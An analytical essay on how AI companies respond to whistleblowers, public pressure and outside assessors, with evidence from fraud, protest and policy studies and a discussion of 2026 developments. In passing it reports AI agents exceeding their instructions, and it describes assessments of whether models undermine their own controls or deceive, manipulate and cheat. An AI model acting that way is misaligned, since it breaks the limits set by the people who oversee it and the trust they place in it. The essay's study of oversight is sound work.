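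Rewards can change how companies respond, too. In Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts warn that the Justice Department's new rewards for tips about criminal fraud may push companies to rush their internal investigations so they can report themselves first. A faster investigation would help when an AI model is ten days from release, but a careless one could clear a dangerous model.

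Paying whistleblowers could also weaken their moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on this. Replacing a whistleblower's lost shares probably carries less of this risk than a large prize, because it leaves them no richer than if they had stayed silent.

### How far the fraud evidence carries over to AI

The findings on retaliation should apply fairly well to AI companies. An AI company has the same motive as a bank to get rid of an employee who embarrasses it, and more power to hurt that employee financially, because so much of the employee's pay is in shares. The findings on rewards apply less well, because the SEC pays every award from a fund financed entirely by penalties for lawbreaking, and releasing a model after a failed safety test may not lead to a penalty.

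Fraud also leaves records that investigators can check years later, such as the invoices and bank statements of a company that reported sales it never made. A dangerous-capability score is a record too, but it doesn't show whether the model would have helped anyone build a weapon. If the company delays the release and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the engineer was right. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office should advise people who aren't sure whether a violation has occurred. That would help when the rules are unclear, but officials might be as uncertain about the danger as the engineer.

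Timing is an even bigger difference. Most of the wrongdoing in the 30 cases was still going on when the person reported it. Where its length was known, it typically lasted about three years, so a report made after eight months could still stop most of the harm. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year, which is fast enough for a long-running fraud but too slow for a model that goes on sale in ten days.

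The AI industry is also too small for researchers to repeat some of these studies. Detecting a 6.9% increase in reports would take about 1,600 reports a year both before and after a change in the law, if reports arrive independently. If 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 staff reported a concern each year, that would be only about 106 reports. Legislators will get an answer sooner by surveying AI workers every year about whether they saw a serious danger, whether they reported it and what happened next.

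## Judging whether public pressure changed company conduct or law

An AI company that changes a policy a month after a protest may have given in, or it may have been planning the change for a year. Campaigners want credit and companies prefer to appear principled, so neither side's account is enough to show which happened.

### A method for assigning credit

An observer should start by writing down what campaigners demanded, from whom, and when. A demand to publish a specific missing test report is easier to check than a demand to "take safety seriously", which almost any later announcement could seem to meet. The date matters because a letter can't have caused a decision made before it was sent.

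The next step is to list other possible explanations for the change. For an AI company, the usual ones are a safety incident, the threat of a new law, a competitor's move, pressure from its own staff, or a plan already under way.

The observer then needs evidence that fits one explanation better than the others. Timing alone is usually weak evidence. If a company makes six safety announcements a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within 30 days after any given protest is about 39%, even if no manager has heard of the protest.

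Internal documents can be more useful. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that pressure caused a change, then finds a board paper discussing the campaign. If such a paper would turn up 60% of the time when pressure was the cause and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to 56%, which is still far from proof.

Finally, did the change last, and did the company give up anything it valued? Pressure can still be the cause if the company gave up little, but such a concession suggests that the pressure was weak or that the company didn't mind making the change.

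The case of OpenAI's exit agreements meets these tests unusually well. The complaint was specific, and OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of Vox's report. No new law or rival's move explains that timing, and the company gave up real leverage over former staff.

### Does public opinion move policy?

The best-known study is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared the influence of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

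Middle-income opinion made almost no difference once the other two were accounted for. A proposed change had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income people wanted it, but that chance rose from about 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from low to high.

Critics of Gilens and Page mostly dispute their conclusion, not their data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the same questions, which makes it very hard to tell which group the government is listening to. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that Gilens and Page's model explains only a small part of why some policies pass and others don't.

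Both sides' figures suggest that popular policy changes are often not adopted. In Gilens and Page's data, changes with 80% support happened only about 43% of the time. Lax and Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies across the US states and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on issues that voters noticed. This is bad news for supporters of AI regulation, which is very popular but a top issue for few voters.

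### Do protests and boycotts move anyone?

Researchers struggle to measure the effect of protests because large ones happen where people already agree with the protesters. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by studying rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009. They compared places where rain kept people away with otherwise similar places that stayed dry. The dry places later gave Republicans more votes, about seven to 14 for each extra protester, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Those protesters were building a local movement before an election, unlike people at a one-off demonstration outside an AI company's office.

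Boycotts have a mixed record. Monroe Friedman (1985) studied 90 American boycotts from the 1970s and judged about a quarter at least partly successful. Brayden King (2011) found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, so publicity may hurt a company more than lost sales do. McDonnell and King (2013) found that boycotted firms announced more good works afterwards, especially when the boycott had attracted media attention. Counting those announcements as concessions would overstate what boycotts achieve.

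Harrison and Scorse (2010) offer better evidence that a campaign can change what companies do. They studied Indonesian factories before and after anti-sweatshop campaigns, comparing those in the targeted districts and industries with other factories. Real wages rose substantially at the targeted factories without a detectable loss of jobs, although profits fell and some smaller plants closed. The raises cost the companies money, which suggests a real change in conduct, and the comparison with other factories helps rule out a general rise in wages as the explanation.

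### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress that month to demand that it remove the moratorium, as did about 260 state legislators in early June and 17 Republican governors in late June. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote margin exaggerates the public's influence. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. The important event came just before the vote, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise with Ted Cruz. They had agreed on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for artists' rights over their own voice and likeness, but within about a day she said the wording didn't satisfy the people who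 most needed protection. Cruz had lost his majority, and he too voted to remove the moratorium.

Pressure therefore probably caused this change, but it was mainly organised pressure from governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians. Many of them cared more about states' rights or deepfakes than about catastrophic risk. AI companies were also divided. Amodei had argued publicly against the moratorium, as he recalls in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

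The result has partly lasted. Less than three months later, California used its power to enact SB 53, which places a real burden on developers. But supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the defence bill, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By 2026 several federal proposals again included preemption, so opponents have had to keep defeating it.

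### Why companies let assessors in

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic pledged to admit outside assessors. Altman responded on September 12 by pledging the same access, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November.

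The companies gave different reasons. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

Jacob Coxon's public warning came only days before the two pledges, which is consistent with public alarm having caused them. But since late August, journalists had also been uncovering a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions every week or two (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Such incidents frighten managers as well as the public, so they could have led to the pledges even if managers had ignored public opinion.

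Even earlier, in July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic had already committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether it follows its own safety framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Public pressure therefore can't explain why Anthropic wanted outside reviewers at all, though it may explain why they got so much access so quickly.

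Outside pressure probably mattered more at OpenAI, but much of it seems to have come from a competitor and the White House. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how competitors influence each other. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

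Google, Meta and xAI are a useful comparison because they signed the same accord. If they admit assessors on similar terms, the accord was probably a major cause. If they don't, competition for staff and the September alarm look more important.

### What the assessors can see and say

OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms can differ. These terms come from Сизов's report, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

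| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Question | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? |
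| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Same as for Apollo Research |

Assessors' level of access determines whether they come across things nobody meant to show them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, so the engineer with the failed dangerous-capability test could tell METR's team about it. An assessor with a narrower task might never meet that engineer. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

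What a review examines matters just as much. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the first and fail the second. Transluce could find that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent, and the public would still not know how well OpenAI guards its model weights.

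Redaction limits how much of the assessors' reasoning the public can check. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

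For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories it had announced in October were much narrower, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, so readers learned how much of its conclusion they had to take on trust.

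Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a verdict isn't enough because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports this argument. Anthropic's worry is also reasonable, because publishing methods for faster AI research could make the AI race worse. One way to address both concerns would be to show the redacted evidence to a second assessor with different views, who could publish whether they reached the same conclusion.

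Publication rights have already given the public new information. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can find out what it couldn't examine.

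None of these rights guarantees that the public will find out quickly. If OpenAI can ask for a delay, an assessor who learns ten days before release that a model failed a test may not be able to tell the public until customers are using it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The October terms answer part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but they don't remove Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although a bank can't order its examiners to leave.

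### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

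The delay doesn't match campaigners' demands. Many wanted a pause in AI development, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. The delay also has several other possible explanations. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing a later stage of training after the summer's incidents, so Anthropic was already worried. Amodei was also proposing legislation, and a company that slows itself down is a more credible advocate for speed limits. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have left a gap anyway.

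A training schedule from before September would help answer that question. If it shows the run starting in November, the delay was real. METR's team may be able to see such a schedule, and Amodei had described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying commitments about pace. For now, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay public pressure caused, or even whether the delay was a full six weeks from the original plan.

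The effect on safety looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It also favours a much longer pause, so it has some reason to find this one inadequate.

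Waiting before using a new model for AI research would achieve more, by the same group's estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is adopting as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

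These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the waits continue as AI research speeds up.

Amodei says six weeks is substantial when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This could be true even if Lifland's estimate is right, because Anthropic might fall behind a competitor without much change in when somebody builds a dangerous model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, but investors don't seem to have minded the delay.

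### Why pressure fades

Public attention usually falls before a legislature finishes its work. In 1972 the political scientist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people become alarmed about a problem, learn how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's warning. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled.

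If attention halves every two weeks, an eighth is left after a six-week recess. The real rate is unknown, but campaigners can prepare for a decline by having a bill ready before the next incident. Downs observed that institutions created during a period of alarm tend to survive it, which is a good reason to ask for a permanent review office instead of a hearing.

A campaign that depends on a few funders is also fragile. A group that gets 60% of its income from one donor may have to dismiss most of its staff if that donor stops giving, and it may avoid demands the donor dislikes. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action could help pass a law, but the group would find it awkward to campaign against Anthropic.

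Employees' fear of speaking openly is a problem even when assessors work in the company's offices. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and OpenAI's October dismissals probably added to their fear. An assessor could survey staff anonymously about whether they held anything back, and publish the share who say yes.

Public campaigns may most often lose what they have won because companies' promises carry no penalties. The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak killed thousands of people in India. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared American plants whose owners had joined the programme with similar plants whose owners hadn't. The members' plants had about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have had if their owners hadn't joined. Joining may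 have protected companies from pressure to do more. The White House accord has no announced penalties either, so AI companies' signatures are weak evidence of changed conduct until somebody checks what the companies do.

### Signs to track each year

An observer should choose the measures in January, before knowing which will look good, and apply them to every frontier developer.

| Sign | What to count | How it can mislead |
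|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Internal reports received, resolved on time and leading to a change | A low number may mean that staff are afraid |
| Reviews before release | Models whose outside review finished before launch, as a share of all models launched | A company may call a launch a "preview" |
| Commitments kept | Dated promises kept on time, late, dropped or impossible to check | Vague promises are easy to keep |
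| Assessors' freedom | Contracts renewed or narrowed, and main findings that rest on redacted evidence | Assessors may avoid topics that would lead to redactions |
| Public attention | Voters who name AI as a top issue without prompting | They may be thinking of electricity bills |
| Campaign funding | Each group's share of income from its largest donor | Several donors may share the same interests |

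The count of commitments needs a separate category for promises that outsiders can't check. Suppose a company made 20 promises for the year. It kept 12 on time, kept three late and dropped one, and outsiders can't check the other four. The share kept on time is therefore between 60% and 80%. If the company could leave out those four, it could report 75%, and it would have a reason to make its promises harder to check.

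A developer's review rate should count only reviews finished before launch, because later reviews can't affect the release. If a developer launches ten models and assessors examine seven of them but finish only four reviews before launch, the rate is 40%.

Several Democrats in Congress told Solender in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and some proposed a special committee on it. Observers can check whether that committee exists by the summer and whether it has voted on a bill.

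Outsiders will be able to check Anthropic's delay even sooner. Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, but he didn't leave that judgment to anyone outside the company. Before the training run starts, METR could ask Anthropic to list the security and alignment improvements it requires, then report whether the company had made them before training began.
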